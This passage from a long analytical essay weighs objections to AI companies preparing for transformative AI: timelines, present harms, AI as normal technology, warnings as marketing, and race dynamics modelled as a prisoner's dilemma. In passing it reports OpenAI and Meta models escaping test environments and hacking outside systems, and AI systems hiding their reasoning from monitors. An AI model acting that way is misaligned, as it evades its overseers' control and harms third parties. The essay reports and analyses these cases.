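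Steven Byrnes (2019), in *Thoughts on Robin Hanson’s AI Impacts interview*, replied that citation counts cannot rule out a surprise. Mathematicians had failed for a century to prove the Poincaré conjecture when Grigori Perelman announced a proof in 2002. He had built on ideas from the 1980s, but nobody knew whether those ideas would lead to a proof until he finished. Hanson could answer that one proof did not transform mathematics as a whole, and that his claim was about progress across all mental tasks, where local jumps average out. But people who wanted to know when that proof would arrive had no warning, and a company faces the same problem if the danger depends on one particular ability.

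The evidence from 2026 mostly fits Hanson's picture of steady progress. METR measured an acceleration at Anthropic, but no system has suddenly pulled far ahead of all its rivals. Even so, it is still hard to predict when transformative AI will arrive. Forecasts differ by decades, and AI Futures has moved its dates by years within months.

Hanson acknowledged that if people have no idea how close they are, the arrival will look nearly random to them even when progress is smooth. He relied on the judgment of experienced AI researchers. He thought they agreed almost uniformly that human-level AI was not close, and said he would be very surprised to meet one who disagreed. By late 2026, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who have worked on AI for decades, both thought human-level AI was likely within a few years. The median expert still disagrees with them, but Hanson can no longer appeal to a consensus.

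### Dangers that do not need a leap

Hanson's 2022 essay ends with a challenge to people who reject foom but still want to work on AI risk now. If AI is not unusually lumpy, he asked, why are early efforts especially valuable? Wei Dai had already suggested four answers in the post that opened *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*:

- People's property rights may not survive once AIs are far more capable than their owners.
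- Keeping an AI's values under control may make it costlier to design and run, so safe systems that arrive late may never catch up with unsafe ones already in use.
- AIs may take over the economy slowly by their own standards but quickly by human ones.
- Superintelligence may follow soon after human-level AI, and it could manipulate what people believe and value.

The second answer has the clearest implications for developers, who have to choose a design before they know which one their rivals will adopt. A participant in the same debate objected that controllability is already part of design, because a completely uncontrollable AI is useless, but conceded that giving an AI the right values is a different and probably much harder task. Customers will pay for a model that follows instructions, but they have less reason to pay for one that would still behave well if it could get away with behaving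 badly.

Hanson replied to such worries in general terms in 2022. He argued that armies limit other armies, tenants can change landlords, and people facing clever AIs would have AI advisers of their own. If an AI that scheduled taxis stopped sending them to passengers, the firm would notice and replace it. Owners have long had to guard against managers who stop answering to them, and liability insurance can cover harm to bystanders. These safeguards could reasonably handle small failures, but no insurer could pay for a catastrophe that destroyed most of what it insured.

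In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson again connected a widespread fear with foom. A reader answered that many people who express that fear in surveys are thinking of slower scenarios. Hanson also discussed the fear that society will drift away from values people care about. In 2022 he had argued that this was a worry about change in general, and that people who held it should try to slow all change, not just AI.

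Byrnes described a slow scenario that could still go badly, in which AI improves over ten or twenty years and its accidents get worse each year. Everyone sees them, but each proposed remedy either fails or makes the AI less useful, so developers keep experimenting with the more powerful designs. He summarized the problem with what he called a standard formula, that if building AGI takes *N* years and making it safe takes *N* + 5, people are in trouble however gradually it arrives.

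OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports part of each view. As Hanson predicted, the problem appeared at a scale the world could survive, and the company responded. But its remedy, cutting off the models' internet access, limits what they can do without showing what they would do if they regained it. Hanson wrote in 2022 that no machine learning system seemed "remotely inclined to mount a coup". Breaking out of a test environment is much less serious than a coup, but it is a loss of control that engineers can study.

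### Preparing for nuclear war in the year 1000

In the 2019 interview, Hanson's interviewers suggested that people could at least start building a field of AI safety, so that trained researchers would be ready later. Hanson compared this to asking people in the year 1000 to deal with modern problems such as nuclear war, social media addiction and police invasions of privacy. He said it would have been silly for those people to found a field to study nuclear annihilation.

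The example is persuasive because those people lacked almost everything they needed, so spending money on the problem would have helped nobody. They could not have said what to prevent because they knew nothing about atomic nuclei. They also had no reliable way to pass their work on, since most of the states whose rulers might have signed a treaty no longer existed by 1945.

Hanson also explained when his example stops applying. He thought the time it takes to build a field should roughly match the time until people need it, and that it was "crazy" to be off by a factor of ten or a thousand. Suppose a field takes 15 years to build, long enough for its founders to train students who then train others. The first atomic bomb came 945 years after the year 1000, which is 63 times as long. A wait of three centuries for AI would be 20 times as long, and a wait of one century about seven times. The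 Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects AGI around 2050, 24 years after 2026, which is only 1.6 times as long. If Legg's date of 2028 is right, it is already too late to build the field from nothing.

By Hanson's own test, the objection to field-building had become weak by 2026 for anyone who takes the median expert's view seriously, and it was not overwhelming in 2019 even on his shortest estimate.

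The history of the atomic bomb suggests that whether planning is premature depends as much on what people know as on how many years remain. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, but he and his readers could have done little about them because nobody knew how to release the energy. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that neutrons might set off a chain reaction. He didn't know which element would work, but he patented the idea and in 1936 assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In 1939, after the discovery of fission, he urged other physicists not to publish their results. A French team published anyway, but the following year Enrico Fermi agreed to withhold a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German scientists had rejected graphite and relied on scarce heavy water, and this probably slowed them down.

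Szilard took a sensible precaution nine years before the first atomic bomb, when he had a mechanism in mind but no design. His case is a favorable example, because people remember the alarms that turned out to be right. But it suggests that useful work can begin once people understand how the harm would happen and can reach those who might cause it. Both are already true of some dangers from AI. People understand how a spy might copy a model, and they know which companies hold the models and how to reach them. It is less clear how a much more capable AI might escape its makers' control, though engineers can study models that have broken out of tests.

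### What waiting saves

Hanson argued in 2022 that money invested now would pay for far more analysis later. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, $1 million grows to about $131 million in a century, but to only $3.2 million in 24 years. The argument is therefore much weaker if the wait is decades instead of centuries.

Dai also questioned whether the field would be short of money. A funder can save money for later, but researchers who do something else this year do not increase the number of researchers available later. If clear warning signs appear, governments and companies will probably offer plenty of money, and a fund saved since 2019 would add little. Another participant compared the work to inventing general relativity, where fifty mediocre physicists could not have replaced Einstein.

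A frontier developer has an extra reason to doubt the savings argument. Its most profitable investment is usually its own next model, so growing its safety money that way would bring the danger closer.

Hanson's claim that safety work needs concrete designs is more convincing. Engineers can analyse a nuclear plant before building it because they have detailed drawings and can ask what would happen if a particular pipe burst or strut broke. Hanson thought that people in 2019 had only vague ideas of what advanced AI would look like, and that most useful work would begin when they could watch a real system go wrong.

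Byrnes agreed that there would be more to do later, but he listed problems that researchers could already work on. The first was how to make AGI safe if people built it with methods like the deep reinforcement learning of the time, which trains a neural network by rewarding successful actions. He also thought the time to make some decisions was already passing. Like Collingridge, he expected that abandoning a dangerous approach would be much easier early on than after anyone could download the finished program.

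Later events supported Byrnes on this point. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them concerned with safety, published a way to train a system on people's judgements of which of two actions was better. They tested it on video games and simulated robots. Five years later, OpenAI used a version of it to train ChatGPT, a product the method had not been designed for. The method also made chatbots much more useful and probably sped up the commercial race, so starting early did not only improve safety.

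As of 2026, Hanson's premise about designs supports working on some dangers now. Developers have systems that write code for days, and employees report that some of these systems hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them. A safety team can examine these systems as closely as Hanson's engineers examine a plant. But its findings may not apply to transformative AI that arrives in 2050, which could work quite differently.

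### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, who helped start Google's AI research group and then became chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, made the same objection. Splinter's *The case against killer robots* (2015) reports his remark that he had no more reason to work on stopping AI from turning evil than on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said that Mars might be crowded and polluted in a few hundred years, but that it was not productive to work on that yet. He thought dangerous AI might come in hundreds or even thousands of years, and he was more worried about what existing AI might do to people's jobs. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he made the same comparison at a conference.

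Ng claimed both that the danger is far off and that nobody knows how to work on it. Stuart Russell (2019) responded to the first claim in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* by comparing the danger to an asteroid. If astronomers found one on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution, because nobody could know beforehand how long it would take. Russell and Allan Dafoe had made a related point in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, noting that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* described the danger at length, had explicitly not claimed that a breakthrough was near.

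The asteroid analogy shows that a distant date does not justify delay, but it makes preparing for AI look too easy. Astronomers could calculate the asteroid's size, speed and path, and engineers could immediately begin designing a rocket. In 2015 nobody had comparable information about a dangerous AI.

Russell's other reply deals with this better. He noted that Ng's comparison makes the danger seem silly partly because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies are spending heavily on building more capable AI. A better comparison, he wrote, would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, eat or drink there. Ng might answer that the engineers would think about air anyway, since passengers would refuse to board without it. But passengers could refuse only because of defects that appeared before launch, not because of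 a fault that appeared only on Mars.

Ng has since changed his argument more than his conclusion. Constantin (2026) reports in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* that Ng told a US Senate forum in December 2023 that the chance of AI causing human extinction in the next century was about one in 10 million. In September 2026 Ng called warnings of extinction from AI "much more science fiction than science" and accused the industry of using them to win publicity and influence regulation.

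If Ng's odds are right, the expected toll is about 800 deaths over the century, counting only people alive today. A company should then spend very little on the danger no matter when it might come, so the objection is about probability rather than timing. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance at more than 10% within a decade, which is at least a million times as high. Neither man can base his figure on past cases. But Ng's figure covers only extinction, and a company can prepare for a disaster that kills thousands without deciding whose estimate is right.

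In October 2026 Ng discussed the attack on Hugging Face at a conference in New Delhi. NDTV Profit's *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026) reports that he described the failures as engineering problems and compared AI with aircraft, which became safe because engineers kept finding and fixing faults. "We are now in the middle of that process with AI," he said. He also wanted the people who run an AI to answer for what it does, and warned that businesses would be tempted to blame a "rogue AI".

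Ng now accepts that engineers can usefully work on controlling AI, which is a more moderate position than comparing safety work to preparing for crowds on Mars. He disagrees with Russell mainly about how bad the failures could be. His comparison with aircraft holds only if AI failures are limited in the way plane crashes were, since engineers could learn from a crash because it killed only the people involved.

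### Imagined futures and the limits of speculation

A further objection comes from the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who in 2007 criticised the ethics of nanotechnology for what he called the "if and then" form of argument. An ethicist begins with a remote possibility, such as tiny devices that connect brains to computers, and then asks what society must do about the resulting inequality between enhanced and ordinary people. Readers soon forget the "if" and debate an imagined future as though it were on its way. Nordmann thought that ethical attention was scarce and that such debates wasted it.

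Planning for transformative AI can easily focus on distant questions and neglect immediate ones. A board might spend a day debating the legal rights of superintelligent machines and never ask who can copy the company's current model. The complaint that speculation takes attention from harms people already suffer raises separate issues.

Lazar (2025), in *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, accepts that much speculation about technology has been poor. He criticises predictions of a machine's effects on society that are based on the machine alone, including some theories of extinction. He proposes staying within a "technological horizon", the range of futures that people can reasonably understand from present technology and institutions. Within it, he argues, ethicists should assume that a system gains a particular ability, ask which features would make harm more likely in the world as it is, and look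 for something that developers could change, rather than predict how everything will turn out.

Lazar's main example is an AI agent that can use a computer without supervision. Such agents would give more power to the large companies whose platforms they ran on, and people can see this without predicting how soon the agents will become reliable. A developer could respond by building agents that work for their users on any platform. Lazar keeps Nordmann's "if" explicit throughout the argument, so people can test the "then" without believing that the ability is coming.

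Lazar thinks such work is most useful when a technology is advancing quickly, discoveries can reach the public soon, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people have some means of influencing them. He admits that it is controversial whether AI discoveries can reach the public that soon, since new technologies often take years to spread. But a company can send a new model to hundreds of millions of existing users in a software update.

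Lazar is less sure whether transformative AI itself lies within the horizon. Predicting the results of unlimited scientific progress would be like predicting what people would ask of a genie that granted infinite wishes. He still thinks the horizon extends far enough, because there is a real chance that such AI will come within ten years. If it does, it will probably resemble current systems in basic design, come from the same companies and enter a society with much the same institutions. Lazar says that someone who expects a new kind of AI in 2060 should reach the opposite conclusion. His argument is therefore stronger for the next ten years than for the second half of the century.

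Companies also have less excuse than philosophers for avoiding the question. A developer that tells investors it intends to build superintelligence is already planning on the assumption that it can be built. Lazar asks whether such developers have considered how voters would keep control over a superintelligence, even a safe one. An outsider can ask this without predicting whether or when superintelligence will arrive, and a company that has no answer has a gap in its own plan.

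### The cost of a false alarm

Even a sound warning can do damage if it comes too early. Hanson compared people who worry about AI with space colonisation enthusiasts, who had announced for fifty years that the time had come, until everyone learned to ignore them. When the time really comes, people may respond too late. He thought a hundred cautious experts could keep their credibility, but would lose it if a hundred thousand excited followers joined them. He also thought it useful to tell a power plant's operators that a pipe could break, but said that anyone who insists it will break soon looks foolish if it doesn't.

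Byrnes answered that in nearly everything he read about AI safety, the writers were careful to say that nobody knew when AGI would arrive. But he admitted that many people who worked on AI safety full-time, himself included, privately thought AGI fairly likely within ten or twenty years, or at least in their lifetimes. He thought they should publicly defend only the claim that nobody knows.

By September 2026, people in the industry had become far less cautious. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he warned that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade. His warning reached 150 million views, according to Constantin, and within days technology workers were posting joke resignations in the same format. Donald Trump called concerns about AI "a hoax", according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*. It is hard to know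 whether earlier warnings had worn out anyone's patience, because Trump also had another reason to dismiss the concerns, which was that he wanted to win a race with China.

A warning can be right and still look false. When perfectly calibrated forecasters give a 10% chance of disaster, nothing happens nine times out of ten. A warning can also look false because people acted on it. Lazar gives the example of researchers who showed that careless use of machine learning would discriminate against minorities. Developers corrected many of the faults, so the harm was smaller than the research had suggested, and someone could now mistake the original concern for exaggeration.

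Early warnings have also had some success. Constantin points out that the European Union's AI Act lists loss of human control and models that copy themselves as risks, alongside cyberattacks and chemical weapons. If AI keeps improving, the public may forgive a wrong prediction about timing more readily than it forgave the space enthusiasts, who had much less progress to show.

A company can prepare without raising an alarm, and so avoid most of the damage to its credibility if the alarm proves false. For example, it can protect a model from theft without publicly warning that the world may end in 2029. When it has to explain its preparations to shareholders, or to staff who must work under the new rules, it can give a probability and say what would change its mind. Dario Amodei took a bigger risk in September 2026 when he warned that AI might be able to take over the internet within a year.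 If September 2027 passes without any sign of such an ability, people will have some reason to discount his next warning.

### What can still wait

Hanson is right that waiting should be the normal response to a distant problem, and that anyone who wants money now should explain why this case is different. In 2026 a developer can justify spending on security, tests of existing models and training people to run those tests. It would struggle to justify a detailed study of how to control a machine whose design nobody can describe, or a large building project based only on one forecaster's predicted date. For work like that, a few people keeping watch may well be enough, as Hanson proposed.

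His advice to wait for a concrete system to appear suits a bank or hospital group better than a frontier developer, whose own engineers will build that system. The bank will never have to repair a model's design, and it can learn from other people's failures. It could ask one employee to follow the evidence and report to the directors twice a year, at almost no cost.

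## The objection that such planning aims at the wrong things

A company could know exactly when transformative AI would arrive and still prepare for the wrong dangers. Some critics think it should focus on the harms AI already causes. Others expect AI to change society so gradually that preparing for superintelligence could make matters worse. Others suspect that such plans mainly benefit the companies that write them.

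### Harms that are happening now

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editors' conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". An existential risk is one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Critics who share the editors' view would rather talk about biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography.

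The objection could mean that the public worries less about these harms after hearing about extinction, or that companies spend less on preventing them, and either could be true without the other.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether news about existential risk draws the public's attention away from immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. Some participants read five headlines and their opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the news would differ only in subject. In the first experiment, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later ones, they also rated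 how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

The extinction headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms:

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of extinction headlines on views of immediate harms |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | AI seemed more capable of causing them (up 0.18 on a five-point scale) |
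| May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | They seemed less serious (down 0.42 on a ten-point scale, a borderline result) |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | No clear effect on capability, likelihood or seriousness |

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses and adjusted their results because, with so many tests, a few will look significant by chance. After the adjustment, the fall in May just missed the usual threshold for significance, and it did not recur in the larger June sample. Extinction may even attract less public attention than other issues. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that campaigns about it have not mobilised people for long, and that concern rises more when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health.

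The experiments cannot show what happens inside a company. Participants could give every danger a high score because they didn't have to choose among them, but a manager with ten testers has to decide what they work on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result also leaves open who gets funding and what regulators attend to. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make well-documented harms less visible.

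If a company's ten testers all spend the year finding out whether a model could help design a pathogen, they may not notice that it encourages a lonely user's delusions. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) note that the harm done by flattering chatbots, including what people call "AI psychosis", surprised most observers. The AI manipulation of elections that many had predicted did not happen. A company should therefore leave some testers free to follow up users' complaints.

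But work on catastrophes takes money from work on present harms only if the company has fixed the total it will spend on both. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year, including $100 million on preventing catastrophes. It could spend another $100 million on present harms by moving 1% of its budget from elsewhere, such as the training of its next model. Under Learned Hand's test for carelessness, a developer should take a precaution if it costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Precautions against present harms often meet this test easily because the probability is close to 1. A developer's work on preventing extinction does not excuse neglecting them.

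There is little good evidence about how companies divide their money between immediate harms and planning for transformative AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that companies' recent communications show strong concern about immediate harms that affect their brands. A company might still ignore a harm that does not embarrass it, and its publications are a poor guide to its spending. Outsiders would need to know how many staff and how much computing time each developer had given to both kinds of work over several years.

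Some work reduces both present and future harm. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the damage AI does today could make other catastrophes worse. For example, if widespread AI-generated lies taught people to distrust all official information, they would cope badly with a pandemic.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with many AI developers about what more advanced AI will do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, and they expect people to remain in control of it. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, still called AI transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution, but he thinks its effects will take decades to unfold.

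This forecast depends on distinguishing three stages. *Invention* produces new methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* turns those methods into usable products. In *diffusion*, people and organisations adopt the products and rearrange their work around them. Invention can be very fast while the other two stages remain slow.

Innovation takes time because a method that does well in tests may be too unreliable to use. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because engineers could not safely use thousands of public roads to train cars that still drove poorly.

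Diffusion can take even longer. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners benefited only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan's slides for a talk also titled *AI as Normal Technology* give a more recent example. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Projections now show the profession growing for decades.

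Narayanan and Kapoor think AI does most of its harm when people use it, not when researchers invent it, so there are many chances to intervene. Because they doubt that anyone can predict the harms in detail, they favour *resilience*, society's capacity to withstand damage and adapt. They contrast it with *nonproliferation*, which means limiting dangerous abilities to a few people or organisations.

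*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) argues that nonproliferation gains at most a few months, because freely available models soon catch up with the best ones. If people have relied on nonproliferation for protection, the danger then reaches everyone at once. The paper instead favours paying people to report security flaws, helping hospitals and power grids test their defences, and screening orders for synthetic biology more carefully. It also warns that many defences against superintelligence would concentrate power in governments and large companies, which would be a serious harm if superintelligence never came.

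Much of this argument concerns what governments should force companies to do. It is weaker against a developer that delays or secures its own model, since the developer is not restricting anyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor also see resilience as having the advantage of not imposing costs on AI companies. But a hospital that has to replace its software because of someone else's model would bear those costs instead, and under a duty of care the developer should pay some of them. Hospitals can take years to replace software, so this kind of preparation also needs to start early.

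The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the boldest users, not the most cautious, set the pace of adoption. Hospitals have been slow to adopt modern software for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but one study found that 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT in clinical decisions.

AI laboratories adopt their own products first, and few rules slow them down. If AI speeds up their research enough, it could become extremely capable before most of the economy has adapted to today's models. AI Futures Project agrees that this progress would be continuous, but compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is also continuous and still dangerous to ski down.

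Evidence from 2026 gives each side some support. METR's estimate that AI caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic fits AI Futures' account of the laboratories. But Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress has been costing more. Narayanan wrote in a September note that many companies and teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. These findings could all be right, since AI can speed up invention in a laboratory without changing much in a factory.

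The attack on Hugging Face is harder to fit into Narayanan and Kapoor's account, because OpenAI's models did the damage during a test. They could say that a model that can reach the internet is already in use, whoever runs it. In that case, developers start using their models long before customers see them, and they need safeguards from that point on.

Narayanan has also narrowed his claim. In September 2025 he and Kapoor wrote that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the technology itself. By July 2026 Narayanan was defending the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity occurred, perhaps through recursive self-improvement. He still did not believe that anything a company achieved in the laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

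In his September note, he also suggested that governments regulate fully automated self-improvement, because people might lose the many small points of contact through which they oversee AI research. A developer that accepts his view of the economy therefore still has a specific danger to prepare for.

A company's directors can accept parts of both views. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that the belief in imminent superintelligence combines claims about where AI is heading with claims about how fast and how far it will go. Directors who doubt the speed can still accept the direction. They could decide now, for example, who must approve each further step in handing AI research over to AI.

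### Warnings as advertising

In August 2026 Meta disclosed that one of its models had escaped a security test and hacked into another company. Common Dreams' *An AI Smarter Than the Humans Running Things Now?* remarked that for firms seeking investors, "a rogue agent doubles as a press release". If a product's dangers frighten its makers, investors may conclude that it is powerful enough to earn them a lot of money.

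Warnings might also help large companies get laws that suit them. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks people exaggerate the risk of an AI takeover. TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington state, quotes him as saying "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because AI will control what information people see. In October 2023 he accused Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of trying to capture regulation of their industry. When AI companies asked for regulation in September 2026, Vice President JD Vance called it a Trojan horse, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026).

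Safety rules can favour large firms even if nobody intends them to. Suppose the law requires an annual audit that costs $10 million. A company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.02% of it on the audit, while a company with revenue of $50 million would spend 20%.

Anthropic answers that the rules it supports spare small firms. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Amodei made this point in October 2025, after David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators. This is a good answer for SB 53, but a stricter system, such as a licence for every new model, could shut out small competitors and publishers of open models.

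The companies also deny that their warnings are advertising, and some of their actions seem unlikely to help them sell software. OpenAI published research on the difficulty of supervising its models, and California is now using that research against it in court. Amodei offered independent auditors permanent access to Anthropic's systems, comparable to its own staff's. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that the warnings were not a "marketing stunt" and that senior people who sounded measured in the press expressed fear in private.

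Savage Minds' *Counterfeit Righteousness* suggests that Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay on slowing down may have been part of a coordinated campaign. Its main reason is that they came within days of each other. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* argues that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom than talk of extinction, and that the faster development that followed made more people worry.

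A company's warning can be true even if the company profits from it. But the profit gives outsiders a reason to look carefully at any rule that would cost the company less than its rivals.

### Plans that make the project respectable

Other critics believe the companies' warnings and object that they are building the technology anyway. A safety plan can help them build it, because officials may think someone is managing the risk, and debate shifts from whether to build superintelligence to how to build it.

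Torres (2026) objects in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* that AI companies are deploying extremely dangerous technologies without people's consent. If that is the problem, even an excellent safety plan does not solve it, because the people at risk have still not agreed.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to found, thinks that nobody has an adequate plan. Its researcher Aaron Scher told TVW that superintelligence built with current methods and understanding would go "catastrophically wrong". *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) challenges the reasoning behind such predictions, which is that an explosion of machine intelligence would lead to superintelligence and then to an AI whose goals fatally conflict with people's. MIRI's objection depends on that reasoning much more than Torres's does, because people can object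 to even a small risk if nobody asked them about it.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement that combined the two concerns. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Hinton was among the first to sign. By November 2026 the idea had reached Congress, where Representative Yassamin Ansari wanted to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

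Developers reply that a ban would also lead to deaths. Amodei argued in 2024 that powerful AI might achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. Developers also argue that less careful rivals would go ahead without them, but this argument is more about competition than planning. The medical benefits are a strong reason to want advanced AI, but they do not amount to consent, and AI far less capable than superintelligence might provide many of them.

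Some companies have accepted part of the objection. In a statement that Narayanan quoted in September 2026, OpenAI wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement should not go ahead "unless and until it can be done safely", and that the decision must also depend on "informed democratic choices". Those conditions resemble those in the October statement, but in that passage OpenAI does not say who would judge whether it had met them. In November Alexandr Wang of Meta asked the industry to rethink its assumption that superintelligence is inevitable.

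A company can partly answer the objection by writing down when it would not build a system at all. If every branch of its plan ends in a release, critics have good reason to see the plan as a way to make the release acceptable.

### Preparations with wide support

People who disagree about superintelligence can still support some of the same measures. Narayanan and Kapoor name three that they share with people who don't see AI as a normal technology: transparency, auditing and legal protection for outside safety researchers. Most other entries in the table are inferences from each position, not endorsements by the people who hold it.

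| Preparation | Critics focused on present harms | Narayanan and Kapoor | Critics of the companies' motives | Supporters of a superintelligence ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Yes: it records harm to today's users | Yes: others can fix the same weakness | Yes: companies cannot choose which failures to publicise | Yes: it shows early losses of control |
| Outside testing | Yes, if it covers bias and harm to users | Yes: they support auditing | Yes: nobody has to take the company's word | Yes: enforcing a ban would require inspectors |
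| Protecting models from theft | Partly: it prevents some misuse | Partly: it gains a few months | Partly: it could become an excuse to restrict open models | Yes: a thief could continue the work elsewhere |
| Helping hospitals and power grids resist attacks | Yes: criminals already attack them | Yes: it is central to resilience | Yes: it protects people outside the large companies | Partly: it may not stop a superintelligence |
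| A rule for halting automated self-improvement | Little direct benefit | Yes, for Narayanan: people keep control of research | Only if outsiders can enforce it | Yes, but they also want a ban |

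## Whether competition excuses a company from acting

A rule for halting automated self-improvement would cost a developer much more than incident reports or better security, because its rivals could carry on while it waited. Developers often give this as their reason for not slowing down alone. It resembles the argument that an employee should stay because someone less careful would take her job:

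1. A company that slows down alone loses its place at the front.
2. A less careful rival takes that place.
3. The world is then no safer than before.
4. The company therefore has no duty to slow down alone.

Even if the argument works, it excuses a company only from precautions that would make it lose its lead. A developer can train staff to test its models, or write contracts that let it withdraw a model, without giving a rival any advantage.

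### Two companies

Suppose that two companies can each be careful or go fast. Commercially, each earns 3 if both are careful and 2 if both go fast. If they differ, the fast one earns 4 and the careful one 1. Each fast company also adds an expected loss of *d* to both, because a disaster would hurt them both. One company's results are then:

| | Rival is careful | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 3 | 1 − *d* |
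| Company goes fast | 4 − *d* | 2 − 2*d* |

The company gains 1 − *d* by going fast, whatever its rival does. The gain is (4 − *d*) − 3 against a careful rival and (2 − 2*d*) − (1 − *d*) against a fast one.

If *d* is 0.4, both companies go fast and get 1.2 each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If *d* is 2, a company does better by being careful even when its rival goes fast, because it gets −1 instead of the −2 it would get by going fast too.

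Competition can therefore trap companies that think the danger is modest. But a company that warns of human extinction should have a *d* far above 1, because no profit could make up for the death of its own shareholders. In this example, it would be careful whatever its rival did. If it races anyway, either it doesn't believe its warnings or it is relying on something the example leaves out.

The example also leaves out everyone except the two companies. When *d* is 0.4, a selfish company goes fast, but a company with a duty of care must also count the harm to strangers. A company that slows down alone removes the danger it was adding, so in this example the world becomes safer and the third step of the excuse is false.

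The excuse works better if a rival would cause the harm anyway. Suppose that one fast company is enough to bring about the whole expected loss, *D*, and that a second adds nothing. Going fast against a fast rival now gains 1 however large *D* is. Against a careful rival, it gains 1 − *D*, which is a loss if *D* is above 1. Each company then wants to do whatever the other does. If *q* is the probability that the rival will be careful, care is the better choice when

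*q* × *D* > 1

With *D* at 10, a company should be careful if it sees more than a 10% chance that its rival will also be careful. With *D* at 100, the threshold falls to 1%. A company that believes the danger is enormous therefore needs some trust in its rivals, but very little.

In reality, a second fast company would probably add some danger, because there would be another model that thieves could steal or engineers could lose control of. If *D* is 10 and the second company adds more than a tenth of that, being careful is again the best choice, even when the rival is certain to race.

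### What makes cooperation likelier

Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield studied this problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They worried that developers would invest too little in safety even if all of them would be better off investing more. They named five factors that make cooperation likelier, and each corresponds to a number in the example:

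| Factor | Meaning | Change in the example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each company expects the others to cooperate | *q* rises |
| Shared upside | Companies value the result of joint care | The 3 rises |
| Low exposure | A company that cooperates alone loses little | The 1 rises |
| Low advantage | A company gains little by exploiting careful rivals | The 4 falls |
| Shared downside | A race would be bad for everyone in it | The 2 falls |

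Small changes in these numbers can matter. If *D* were 10 and a careful company facing a fast rival earned 1.5 instead of 1, perhaps because some customers preferred it, the company would need only about a 5% chance that its rival would be careful.

Askell and colleagues suggested that developers correct false beliefs about whether cooperation is possible, work together on safety research, open their work to outside oversight, and reward high standards. The employees' letter of July 2026 helped correct those false beliefs.

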